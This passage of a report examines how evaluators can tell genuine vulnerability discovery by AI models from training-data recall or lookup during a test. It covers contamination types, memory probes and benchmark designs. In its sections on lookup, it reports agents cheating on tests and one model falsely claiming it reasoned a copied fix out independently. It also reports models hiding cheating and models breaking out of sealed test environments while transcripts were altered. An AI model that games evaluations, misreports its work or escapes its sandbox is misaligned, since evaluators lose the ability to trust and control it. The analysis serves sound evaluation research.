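Newer flaws may be harder to find than older ones, so the evaluator can run two models with different cutoffs on the same flaws, as Dozono and colleagues did by accident. If one model's training data cover both groups about equally, any drop in its score on the newer group is probably due to difficulty. A larger drop for a model whose training data end between the two groups would then suggest that it scored lower partly because it hadn't seen the newer flaws in training. However, the model with the later cutoff is usually also more capable, and the difference in difficulty between the groups may vary from model to model. Testing several models with earlier cutoffs and several with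 later ones would make it easier to tell whether the cutoff or something else about the models explains the result.

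## Telling discovery from recall and lookup

Score comparisons apply only to groups of flaws. To find out where a particular answer came from, an evaluator has to ask separately whether the training data included information about the flaw (exposure), whether the model can still produce that information in some form (recall), and whether the model relied on it in this answer (use).

A model can use remembered information about a vulnerability only if it saw that information in training and can recall it. Evidence of use is therefore also evidence of exposure and recall, and an evaluator who can rule out exposure can rule out the other two. Exposure does not prove recall, since a model may retain nothing from an advisory it trained on. Even a model that could describe a flaw from memory may still find it by reading the code. An agent can also look up the answer during the test, regardless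 of what its training data contained.

| Question | Best evidence for yes | Best evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The text appears in a public copy of the training data | Someone archived the weights before the flaw's first public trace |
| Recall | The model reproduces details that nobody gave it | Many varied attempts to draw out the details fail |
| Use | The answer contains details found only in the published fix or advisory | Nothing conclusive, if the model can recall the flaw |
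| Lookup during the test | The transcript shows the agent opening the answer | The agent worked in a sealed environment and the transcript shows no lookup |

### Searching open training data

The most direct way to check for exposure is to search the training data, but very few developers publish all of it. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared several open model families and found that only Ai2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 gave complete access to the data from every stage of training. They searched the OLMo 2 data with infini-gram, an index that can find a phrase of any length in a huge collection of text.

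They needed texts that the models had not trained on, so they searched the training data for every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate. They accepted a text as absent if fewer than 20% of its runs appeared.

An evaluator could search the same index for a flaw's CVE identifier, a distinctive sentence from its advisory or the lines that the fix added. The search would also cover post-training data, which for OLMo 2 includes WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Outsiders cannot check this kind of data at OpenAI or Anthropic.

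If the search finds the advisory, the model's training data included it. If the search finds nothing, exposure is much less likely but still possible, because the search matches exact wording and would miss a paraphrase of the advisory or a slightly different version of the repair. The result also applies only to the model whose data the evaluator searched. Most claims of discovery involve commercial models, which are much more capable than the OLMo models and have different training data.

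### Membership inference

For other models, researchers try to detect exposure from the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the tester tries to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. The tester computes a score for the text, such as perplexity, and infers exposure if the score crosses a threshold. Perplexity tends to be lower on text the model has trained on.

Researchers often rate these methods by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a method gives a random text from the training data a more suspicious score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of four sizes, and the best averaged 0.68.

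A method with an AUC of 0.68 is of little help in judging a single flaw. Suppose that 50 of 100 advisories were in the training data, and that the tester sets the threshold so that the method wrongly flags 5% of the others, or two or three advisories. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the method will correctly flag only about 16% of the advisories that were in the data, or about eight. For an advisory that the method does not flag, the probability that it was in the data falls from 50% to 47%.

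The methods can do even worse than this. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on models saved partway through training, using text from before and after that point in the training run. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups of text should have differed only in whether the model had trained on them yet. On the Pythia models, a family of small open models, every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. Training on a well-known vulnerability may be easier to detect, since a popular advisory may appear in the data many times, while these models had seen most texts at most once. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier work had more success with text from GitHub, where fix commits usually appear.

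Many encouraging results in this field come from mistakenly comparing texts written at different times, whose wording differs. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the texts in the training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as the texts outside it. *CheckMIABench* describes how Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words alone, without consulting the language model. The classifier identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, and beat every published method on that benchmark. Someone who compared advisories from before and after a cutoff could make the same mistake, because newer advisories mention newer software versions and years. When Shi and colleagues deliberately let the two groups differ, AUC moved by as much as 0.42.

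Another difficulty is that the tester has to choose which of a flaw's public texts to check. If the method finds no sign that the model trained on the advisory, the model may still have trained on the fix commit. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) names the similarity between texts inside and outside the training data as one reason the signal is hard to isolate.

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many texts to judge whether a model was trained on a whole collection. It is better suited to checking whether a developer trained on a published test set than whether one discovery was new. According to *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), the statistical tests used for this need labelled examples from inside and outside the training data. Outsiders rarely have confirmed training examples for a commercial model, and if they use texts from after the model's release as the outside examples, the dates can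 mislead them again.

### Memory probes

A memory probe tests whether a model can recall material, not whether it was exposed to it in training. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. They judged that 47 had, or probably had, at least some data leakage, which includes test material reaching the training data. They then probed seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, with material from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities in public C and C++ projects.

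For each of 100 commits, Evertz and colleagues gave each model the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of its message, and asked for the full message. They then did the same with the first halves of 100 functions. No model reproduced any message or function, exactly or approximately.

This is good evidence against frequent verbatim recall. A model that could complete 3% of such messages would have about a 95% chance of completing at least one in a hundred. But the probe did not test whether the models knew what was wrong with the code. An answer counted as an approximate match only if at least 75% of the distinct words in the two texts combined appeared in both. If the original message were "Fix heap overflow in parser by checking length before copy", a model might answer "Add a length check before copying to prevent heap overflow in the parser". The model would be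 right about the type of flaw, its location and the fix, but the answer would count as a failure because the texts share only 6 of 17 distinct words, or 35%.

To test whether a model recalls the substance of a known flaw, a tester could give it only the names of the project and the function and ask what flaw people had found there. The tester would also need to ask the same question about functions with no known flaw, because a model that always answers "a missing length check" will sometimes be right.

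*LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models know the details of a flaw. It asked models about 500 CVE records but paired each with the details of a different flaw. The models often accepted the wrong details and reasoned from them, and the paper concludes that language models do not inherently distinguish individual CVE records. The models may not have known the right details, but they could also have known them and deferred to the text in the prompt.

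Post-training can also discourage a model from reciting text it remembers. To check for this, Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, and it still reproduced none of the originals. If those 1,000 included the messages in the probe, the model had certainly seen them and the probe failed to detect it, which would count against the probe. If they did not, the result shows only that this fine-tuning failed to get the model to recite text it might remember.

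They also searched Common Crawl for web addresses connected with the PrimeVul projects' repositories, found none, and concluded that such material was probably not in the pre-training data. But they searched only the snapshots listed in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and the seven models came out in 2024 and 2025. Developers also get code from collections that others have built directly from GitHub, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2. And a search for repository addresses would not find an advisory or a technical write-up on another site. The search is therefore very little help in determining what the newer models trained on, and the paper seems too confident in calling it "strong evidence" that there was no leakage.

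A more persistent probe gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a set of 500 tasks in which a model repairs a bug, usually not a security bug, in an open-source Python project. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the published fix and could change its approach after each reply. Each of the three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini returned the corrected rule for valid usernames in the web framework Django when given only the task's identifier.

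A questioner who knows the answer can easily reveal it. OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand, but it published examples without an overall rate. The examples also vary in strength. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from an Astropy file word for word, but the comment was in the old code and the fix deleted it. This shows that the model had memorized the old file, and is weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

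The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI tested newer models, let the questioner adapt, and used tasks that people had copied and discussed widely online. Most commits in PrimeVul have probably received far less attention. Still, OpenAI's results show that a model's failure on one fixed prompt is weak evidence that it cannot recall something.

### What leaked test data can do to a score

Evertz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model had trained on. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, to classify functions as vulnerable or not, using PrimeVul and two similar labelled datasets. They then trained further copies with between 20% and 100% of the test functions added to the training data. Adding 20% raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost in proportion to the share added.

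In the earlier formula for score comparisons, exposure adds e(s − u) to a score, where e is the share of items with exposure and s − u is the advantage from exposure. With e at 0.2, the measured gain implies an advantage of roughly 0.40 to 0.55, so the model became much better at the functions it had trained on. The conversion is approximate because F1 is not a simple average over items.

Evertz and colleagues describe the effects they measured as illustrative lower bounds, but as estimates of leakage in a commercial model, these effects could just as well be too high. CodeT5+ processed the leaked functions ten times at the very end of its training, each with the correct label. A large model that processed an unlabelled fix commit once during pre-training would probably retain much less.

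In *BenchGuard*, Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect when models classified vulnerabilities from public databases. Scores rose when training and test records overlapped, and the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap, so the researchers attribute it to leakage rather than a better model. Their method reduces the problem by giving less weight to near-duplicate and boilerplate records in training. It also applies statistical tests to a model's answers to identify results that genuine reasoning would be unlikely to produce.

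*BenchGuard* measures how much a known overlap inflates a score, but it does not show what a commercial model trained on. Its statistical tests might raise suspicion about such a model's results, but they could not identify the text a particular answer came from.

### Signs of recall in an answer

A model's answer can itself show that the model used remembered material. In one SWE-bench task, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and correctly gave the Django version that added it as about 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI concludes that the model had information from the release notes.

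*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a larger search for such signs by Endor Labs, a software-security company that ranks coding agents. The tasks come from past vulnerability fixes in open-source projects, and an agent has to write code that both works and is secure. Endor Labs instructs agents not to recover an existing fix by any method, so it counts recall as cheating. Compagna accepts that remembering a fix is not wrong in ordinary programming.

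In June 2026, Endor Labs had 182 confirmed cases of cheating and classed 137 of them, or 75%, as training recall. Six others involved a repaired copy of the code in the agent's workspace, and in the remaining 39 the agent used the project's history or the web. The 75% is a share of the cheating cases, not of all answers. Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work*, a secondary account of a different Endor Labs test, reports 38 confirmed cases of cheating in 200 tasks for Claude Fable 5, nearly all of them recall.

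The reviewers looked for details that an agent could hardly have worked out for itself. They found comments hundreds of characters long that matched the published fix word for word, and answers that repeated its unusual phrasing, exact configuration names and occasional typos. Some answers contained the flaw's CVE identifier, which the task had not mentioned. In a task from Plone, a website management system, the agent's code had the same lists of allowed and forbidden file types as the fix, with the same comments explaining them.

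Two programmers may well add the same check independently, but they will not write the same long comment with the same typing error, and nobody can derive a vulnerability's catalogue number by reading code. Such matches are strong signs that the model recalled the vulnerability or looked it up. They do not prove recall by themselves, because the agent may have copied the text from a file or web page during the test, so the reviewer also has to read the transcript.

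Compagna gives no error rate for Endor Labs' own classification. Removing cheating also accounts for only part of the changes in the company's rankings. Claude Opus 4.8's security score with one agent program fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, but Endor Labs corrected scoring mistakes at the same time.

Repairing a flaw also differs from finding one, because a repair contains many lines of code and comments in which copied wording can show. An agent that looks for flaws may produce only a function name and a short explanation in its own words, so it could rely on memory just as much without leaving anything a reviewer would recognise.

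If an answer shows no sign of recall, that is only weak evidence of discovery. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, 40 of which rely on recall. Half of those 40 show a visible sign of it, and none of the other 60 do. A reviewer will catch 20 answers, but 20 of the remaining 80, or one in four, will also rely on recall. The share would be higher for short reports of flaws, where signs are rarer.

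Models may also alter what they remember. In a later post about Claude Opus 5, *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, Compagna reports a pattern called "recall-then-diverge". Judging by the name, the agent starts from a remembered fix and then departs from it, which would make copied text harder to find.

Differences between the tests may explain why Endor Labs' results seem to contradict the failed probes in *Chasing Shadows*. Endor Labs mostly tested much newer models, and its agents could see the whole project, which is a far stronger reminder than half a commit message. Endor Labs also counted a single copied comment as recall, while *Chasing Shadows* required most of a text.

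Changing the task can test more directly whether a model is using a remembered fix. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) proposes giving the model the wrong location for a flaw. A model that depends on the given location should try to repair the wrong code, whereas one that remembers the published fix is likely to ignore the location and produce that fix. The test is weaker with capable models, which may notice that the location is wrong and find the real flaw unaided. A reviewer would still need to check whether the repair matches the published one in details that the code does not dictate. Compagna mentions renaming and rearranging the code instead, so that a model does not recognise it.

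### Answers found during a test

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses the term "acquired contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer during a test. This contamination is specific to one run of one model in one environment, so the people who build a test set cannot certify that it will never happen. The evaluator has to check each run, and Angulo and colleagues want "unknown" to be an acceptable entry for runs that nobody has checked.

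In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its old test records for such cases. It had language models read the transcripts alongside the intended solutions and rate their confidence that the agent had cheated. People then checked the cases the models flagged.

On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, the search identified three cases of GPT-5 finding an answer or walkthrough online, and one of o3 doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in a project's history, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

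CAISI estimates that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified succeeded this way. These are lower bounds because the reviewing models may have missed cases. The figures also cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and the problem can be much worse in particular set-ups. With one agent program, Endor Labs counted 24 cases of history or web lookup for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.6.

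Copies of the repaired code can also be in unexpected places. In one of Compagna's examples, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on Mako, a Python package for producing web pages, in a workspace that also held an installed copy of the package with the flaw already fixed. The agent printed the repaired function from that copy and reproduced it character for character, including a comment that cited an issue number. Someone who saw only the finished code could have mistaken this for recall from training.

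The agent then wrote that the installed copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", but the transcript contained no earlier draft or idea that the copy could have confirmed. A model's own account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar problem in 2026, finding that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five, from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI counts any action outside a task's rules as cheating, so its finding covers much more than looking up answers.

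An agent's actions are better evidence than its own account of them. A transcript that records every command and its result shows which files and pages the agent opened. It might also settle how Claude Opus 4.8 knew that fixes were missing from Hacktron's copy of libheif. If the model opened newer libheif code before naming the fixes, it probably compared the two versions. If it named them without opening anything, it more likely recalled them.

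Evaluators often just tell the agent not to look things up, as Neef and colleagues did in the WordPress study. Compagna thinks that stricter instructions have reduced lookups by newer models. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a control, because the test would then depend on the model obeying them. It is safer to remove the project's later history, delete installed copies of the software and cut off the network. But in a July 2026 evaluation, models broke out of their isolated test environment and reached outside systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so evaluators also need network activity records that the agent cannot access.

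## Building tests from flaws with no public past

Sealing a test environment stops an agent from looking up the answer, but removes nothing from the model's training data. Evaluators can instead test the model on flaws that the training data could not have described. Some keep replacing their test flaws with newer ones. Others write new flaws themselves, use private code, or rewrite public code so that a model is less likely to recognise it. Each method still lets some contamination through, and several make the test less like a search for real flaws.

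### What keeping a test private achieves

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test unpublished prevents only one of five types of contamination. They order the types so that the usual remedy for each one does not stop the next. The examples here apply their scheme to vulnerabilities.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | A crawler copied the test set and its answers | Keep the test private |
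| Derivative | The document behind the item | The test is private, but its author wrote it from a public advisory | Check the sources of each item |
| Temporal | A later event that settled the answer | The item asks whether a crash is a security problem, and an advisory has since said so | Use questions still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar items | The flaw is new, but thousands of advisories describe the same pattern | Alter the items without changing the skill they test |
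| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The agent opens a repaired copy of the code | Seal the environment and review the transcript |

The main problem for security tests is derivative contamination, where a private test is based on public material that the model may have trained on. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. They say the problem is widespread in expert fields such as cybersecurity, where the right answer has to be publicly documented before anyone can build a test on it. A security company could write 50 questions from CVE records, keep them private, and still be testing a model that trained on all 50 advisories.

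The boundaries between the types are less clear for vulnerabilities than the table suggests. A fix commit can be both the source of a test item and the event that settled whether the code was flawed, so it could count as derivative or temporal. The scheme works better as a checklist for evaluators than as a way to classify a particular leak.

Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders check how well published evaluations report these controls. The coders' agreement was low, ranging from 0.00 to 0.35 across eight questions with a median of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One coder who repeated five documents scored 0.84 against their own earlier answers. The zeros are partly due to the measure, which can fall to near 0 when nearly every answer is "absent", even if the coders mostly agree. On acquired contamination, the coders did disagree,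 often about whether the question applied to a document.

The reporting rates are therefore rough, but very low. None of the 38 documents in the final count dealt with all five types. None fully reported a control for derivative contamination, and only 11% mentioned it.

### Fresh disclosures every month

N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, replaces its cases every month so that it doesn't rely on old advisories. Its creator, mufeedvh, explains in *N-Day-Bench*, a post on the forum Hacker News, that it draws on new GitHub security advisories for projects with at least 10,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It drops advisories that don't point clearly to a single fix, and takes the code from the last commit before the patch.

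One model reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model under test starts with a hint about where the dangerous input ends up and gets up to 24 commands to explore the code and write a report. A third model grades the report without being told which model wrote it.

If a model's training ended before the advisories came out, this design keeps them and most later write-ups out of its training data. It doesn't exclude earlier traces, such as a fix published months before the advisory. Giving the agent the older code hides the fix during the test but does not remove it from the training data. The popularity rule may make this problem slightly worse, since model developers are more likely to have collected code and discussion from well-known projects. mufeedvh claims only that the monthly refresh keeps the test ahead of contamination "or at least makes the contamination window honest".

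One reader of the post described a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 used all 24 commands without finding the file it was supposed to examine, then submitted a report that the grading model rated "excellent". GPT-5.4 could not find the file either, but gave up after nine steps and failed. Either the grader accepted a wrong report, or the report was right and Opus 4.6 must have relied on the hint and on memory or guesswork, which the test is meant to exclude.

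Another reader found what looks like a grading mistake. GLM-5.1 scored 93 for claiming that a program did not reject a certain kind of link, although the code it quoted contained the check.

These are two anecdotes from a comment thread, so they do not show how often this happens, but they make it risky to read the April 2026 scores as discovery rates. AI Beat lists those scores as 83.93 for GPT-5.4, about 80 for GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6, 77.18 for Kimi K2.5 and 68.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The April run also had no cases without a flaw, so it could not measure false alarms. mufeedvh agreed to add a false-alarm rate starting with the next run.

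Fresh cases are also scarce. Detecting a 6-point gap between older and newer flaws required about 770 flaws per group in the earlier example. At April's rate of 47 a month, collecting that many would take more than 16 months, and by then the first ones would no longer be fresh.

### Public flaws with hidden answers

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) controls what the model can see during the test much more carefully, but it uses a fixed set of public flaws. The researchers collected 95 CVE records credited to an AI analyser made by AISLE, the company that also ran open-weight models on the FreeBSD flaw. All of the researchers worked for AISLE or were affiliated with it.

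The test used one vulnerable version of each of eight projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the task-management program WeKan. Ten small or inexpensive models each scanned the code for each flaw four times with a generated briefing about the code and four times without. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) over four scans.

The model gets the code and the names of one to seven files to examine. It does not get the CVE identifier, the description, the fix or the expected mistake, and the researchers checked its instructions for leaks. Another model grades the reports without being told which model wrote them. It accepts a report only if the code path, cause, attack condition and consequences all match the known flaw.

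These safeguards are good evidence that nobody gave the model the answer during the test, but they are not evidence about what it saw in training. The CVE records are public, and Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that training contamination "cannot be excluded". Although an AI system found the flaws first, a crawler can collect the resulting advisories like any others.

One result weakly suggests that memory was not the main reason for the models' success. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. The C projects (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and Apache's web server) are among the best-known open-source programs, so people have probably written more about their flaws. If the models mostly recalled advisories, the C flaws should have been easier to find. But these programs are also large and complicated, and memory could have raised both scores without changing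 which was higher.

A firmer check is possible for one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was released with open weights in August 2025 and found 40 of the 95 flaws. An outsider could use the published dataset to look up the first public trace of each of those 40 flaws and count how many appeared after the model's release.

Even then, HoF-Bench would not measure how well a model searches a whole program. Each task names the relevant files, which removes much of the search because they contain a median of only 911 lines in total. The set also leaves out every flaw that AISLE's analyser missed, which probably makes it easier for similar systems than a random sample of real flaws. Every task contains a flaw. The models reported 3.4 separate problems for each known flaw they found, or 4.1 with the generated briefing, and nobody checked whether the others were real.

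### Moving a flaw into another program

Evaluators can take a known flaw from one program and write an equivalent flaw into another, as ZeroDayBench does for its 22 tasks. No advisory for the second program can describe the flaw, because it did not exist there until the evaluators added it. The "zero-day" in the benchmark's name is simulated, since the second program's maintainers don't know about the flaw only because it isn't in the software they publish.

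A transplanted flaw is a variant of an earlier flaw by design, and the original advisory may still be in the training data. Finding the transplanted flaw is therefore only weak evidence that the model could find the same mistake without a precedent.

To measure how much the precedent helps, an evaluator could transplant two groups of flaws, one published well before training ended and one first published after someone archived the model's weights. If the groups were equally hard, a higher score on the older flaws would suggest that the original reports had helped. The comparison would need many more than 22 tasks, because if a model solves 11 of 22, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 31% to 69%.

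A transplanted flaw may also follow different conventions from the code around it, whereas real flaws usually arise from a program's own history and its developers' habits. A model could notice the odd style without understanding the mistake.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test with planted flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK*, an analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), counts 63 flaws in the final. To avoid contamination, the organisers wrote most of them by hand, using past n-days as inspiration.

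The survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes organisers adding flaws to the commit history of projects such as the Linux kernel and nginx, then asking teams to identify the commits that introduced them. Neither project was in the final, so the survey is probably describing the semifinal.

The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). This is strong evidence that the systems found flaws no one had reported before, but language models may have contributed little to many of those finds. The systems also used fuzzers, and Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws by running ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the vulnerable parts of the programs.

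The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that advantage. But for 15 of the 22, the organisers had given the systems a specific code change to inspect, and only the other seven required searching a whole program.

Some flaws were also plainly artificial, including a few backdoors that the organisers had labelled with a "flag" string, as in a hacking contest. Older synthetic tests have worse problems of this kind. The Juliet Test Suite contains more than 80,000 artificial cases, and Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that its file names reveal the type of flaw. They cite earlier research in which detection accuracy was on average 10.5% higher on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real flaws.

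Planting a flaw in public software creates another route for contamination, because the correct code is public too. Comparing the original project with the altered version shows what the organisers changed, just as a fix commit shows which lines were wrong in an ordinary known flaw. A model that has memorised a check from the original code might detect that it is missing. How often this happens is unknown, but OpenAI's memory probe showed that models have memorised some public code.

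The organisers included some controls. At least eight challenges had no planted flaw, and five of the 13 reports that the systems had to assess described flaws that did not exist. Two teams whose systems could reject reports got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, only slightly better than the eight that a system would have got by accepting every report.

The code changes without a planted flaw were also much larger, at about 3,200 to more than a million lines, compared with 163 to 1,407 for those with one. A system could have told the two groups apart by size alone.

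A program without a planted flaw may still have real ones. DARPA reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 18 real flaws in the competition's software, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. DARPA also said it would publish the challenges, so developers can now train new models on them. Anyone testing those models has to plant new flaws.

### Private code

Private code avoids the problem of a public original if its owner has never published any version. Its flaws can also be real, as in the Teamscale study, which used a company's own records of security bugs.

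Private programs often contain open-source libraries, so an evaluator should exclude flaws in those parts. Programmers may also have pasted code or bug reports into an AI assistant whose developer trains on conversations. Testing a commercial model can itself expose the program, because the evaluator has to send the code to the company that runs the model. If the company keeps the code and trains on it, the next model will have been exposed to the program, and perhaps to the flaws that the first model reported. Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines avoids this.

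The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot check it. The owner could give a third party a hash of the code and answers beforehand, which would show that nobody changed them after seeing the results, but not that the flaws are real or the sample is fair. Few companies will share this kind of code, so the test is also likely to reflect only one program and one team's habits.

### Rewritten code

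An evaluator who has only public flaws to test with can rewrite the code so that it looks different but behaves the same. Simple changes include renaming functions, removing comments and reordering independent parts. Splitting functions or changing how the program stores its data would disguise the code more thoroughly.

The evaluator then has to confirm that the behaviour is the same. The project's tests should give the same results before and after the rewrite. An input that triggered the flaw in the original code should still trigger it, and the rewritten fix should still prevent that.

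Rewriting the code makes it harder for a model to match it with remembered text, but the model may still recognise the program from what it does and recall the flaw. A lower score on the rewritten code may not mean that the model had relied on memory, because removing clear names and comments makes code harder for any reader to understand.

Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting results for both the original and altered items. They treat a drop larger than chance as evidence that the model relied on familiar patterns, but not as proof. An evaluator can get further by rewriting a second group of flaws that the model cannot have seen. In an invented example, rewriting lowers the score on old flaws from 50% to 35%, and on unseen flaws from 40% to 32%. The amount that lost recognition contributed to the drop on the old flaws is then about

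(50 − 35) − (40 − 32) = 7 points

The calculation assumes that harder reading costs both groups the same 8 points.

### The designs compared

In the table, an earlier report is any public trace of the flaw in the tested program. An earlier copy is a public version of the program, with or without the flaw, that could help a model find it. A close variant is a similar flaw with a public description.

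| Design | No earlier report | No earlier copy | No close variant | No access to the answer during the test | Resemblance to real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly n-days (N-Day-Bench) | Only if the first public trace came after training ended | No | Unchecked | Only with no web access | High: real flaws in popular projects |
| Fixed set of public flaws (HoF-Bench) | No guarantee | No | Unchecked | Yes, apart from the file names | High, but limited to flaws an AI analyser found |
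| Transplanted flaws (ZeroDayBench) | Yes, until someone publishes the tasks | No, if the second program is public | No | Only if the original program is out of reach | Medium: a real mistake in an artificial place |
| Planted flaws (AI Cyber Challenge) | Yes, until someone publishes the challenges | No: the correct version is public | Doubtful: past flaws were the models | Only if the original project is out of reach | Varies: some were plainly artificial |
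| Private code with unpublished flaws | Yes, if nobody has shared them | Yes, apart from open-source parts | Unchecked | Usually, since nothing is online | High for that program |
| Rewritten public code | No | Disguised | No | Only with no web access | A real flaw in less natural code |

Whether a model can get the answer depends mostly on how the evaluator runs the test. *Introducing dfbench v1*, the security company depthfirst's account of its own test, describes removing references to the patch as well as cutting off the network and the software's later history. Evaluators who plant flaws in public software also have to remove any installed copy of the original.

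A flaw planted in private code can meet the first four conditions if the evaluators write it after the developer finishes training the model and find no close public precedent. The evaluators' skill then determines whether it resembles a real flaw.

### A planted flaw with a control

Suppose a company has a private program for booking meeting rooms. Staff can share a booking through a link and cancel the link later. The program should check that the link is still active every time someone asks for the booking. The evaluators plant a flaw by making the program check only on the first visit, so a person who has already opened the link can keep reading the booking after someone cancels the link.

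The test designers write the flaw after archiving the model's weights, so no training data describe it. They also search public advisories for similar mistakes. They will certainly find other programs that fail to withdraw access properly, so the flaw belongs to a known class. They can still reject the design if they find a flaw with nearly the same code or the same sequence of events.

The control is a second version of the program in which the check happens on every request. The evaluators reorganise the code that handles links in both versions and change about the same number of lines in each, so that neither the size nor the style of the change reveals the flaw. Both versions pass the company's ordinary tests, but the flawed one fails a private test that opens a link, cancels it and then requests the booking again.

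The evaluators give the model one version in each session without telling it whether that version contains a planted flaw. The model has no network access or project history, and cannot see the private test. Because results vary, the evaluators should run several sessions per version and decide beforehand how to combine them. In HoF-Bench, when a model found a flaw in any of its four scans, it missed that flaw in at least one other scan 62% of the time.

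One pair of versions provides little evidence about a model's general ability, so suppose the evaluators prepare 50 pairs with different flaws. They count one result per version. The model reports the planted flaw in 30 of the 50 flawed versions, a detection rate of 60%. It also reports the corresponding flaw in 12 of the 50 controls, where the code is correct, a false-alarm rate of 24%.

Without the controls, the evaluators would have seen only the 60%. Part of that score may come from a habit of suspecting any code that handles permissions. The false alarms also matter when someone uses the model on ordinary software, where most code does not contain the flaw in question. If 5% of the places it examined had such a flaw and both rates stayed the same, the share of its reports that were correct would be

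(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.24) ≈ 0.12

In the test, where half the versions had the flaw, 30 of its 42 reports (71%) were correct.

The model will probably report other problems in both versions. The evaluators should not automatically count these as false alarms, because the control lacks only the planted flaw. Someone has to check them by hand, and some may be real flaws that the company did not know about.

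## Showing that a flaw found in live software is new

Evaluators know that a planted flaw is new because they know when they wrote it. A flaw that a model finds in live software may have been there for years, and someone may already have reported it, fixed it in another copy of the code or described it on a forum. Such a find can still be strong evidence of discovery if the people claiming it keep proper records and search thoroughly for earlier reports.

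### The forward-looking test

In a forward-looking test, evaluators run a fixed model on the current version of a program and record its output and the time. They then send the reported flaws to the maintainers, who decide which are real. Because the maintainers decide after the run, the model cannot have had access to their decisions.

The design also avoids the uncertainty about training cutoffs. Let O be the time of the output. The model cannot have trained on anything published after O, so L, the last training date, must be earlier. If F, the first public trace of the flaw, is later than O, then

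L < O < F

and there was nothing public for the model to remember or look up. Evaluators know O exactly, but it is difficult to show that F is later than O. Even then, the developer may have had private material about the flaw, such as a user's coding session.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they turned to zero-days because it is hard to tell whether a model is using skill or memory when it works on known flaws. When they gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview some known Linux kernel flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They argue that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". This follows from their definition of a zero-day as a bug that nobody knew existed, but a finder can rarely show that nobody knew. Schneier, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes a weaker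 definition from AISLE, which requires only that the maintainers did not know of the flaw when they received the report.

Each meaning of "new" therefore needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Unseen by the model | No trace from before the output, or from before someone archived the weights |
| Undisclosed to the public | A thorough search that finds nothing earlier than the output |
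| Unknown to the maintainers | The maintainers' word, after they have checked their private reports |
| A new type of mistake | A comparison with known types, which few finds would pass |

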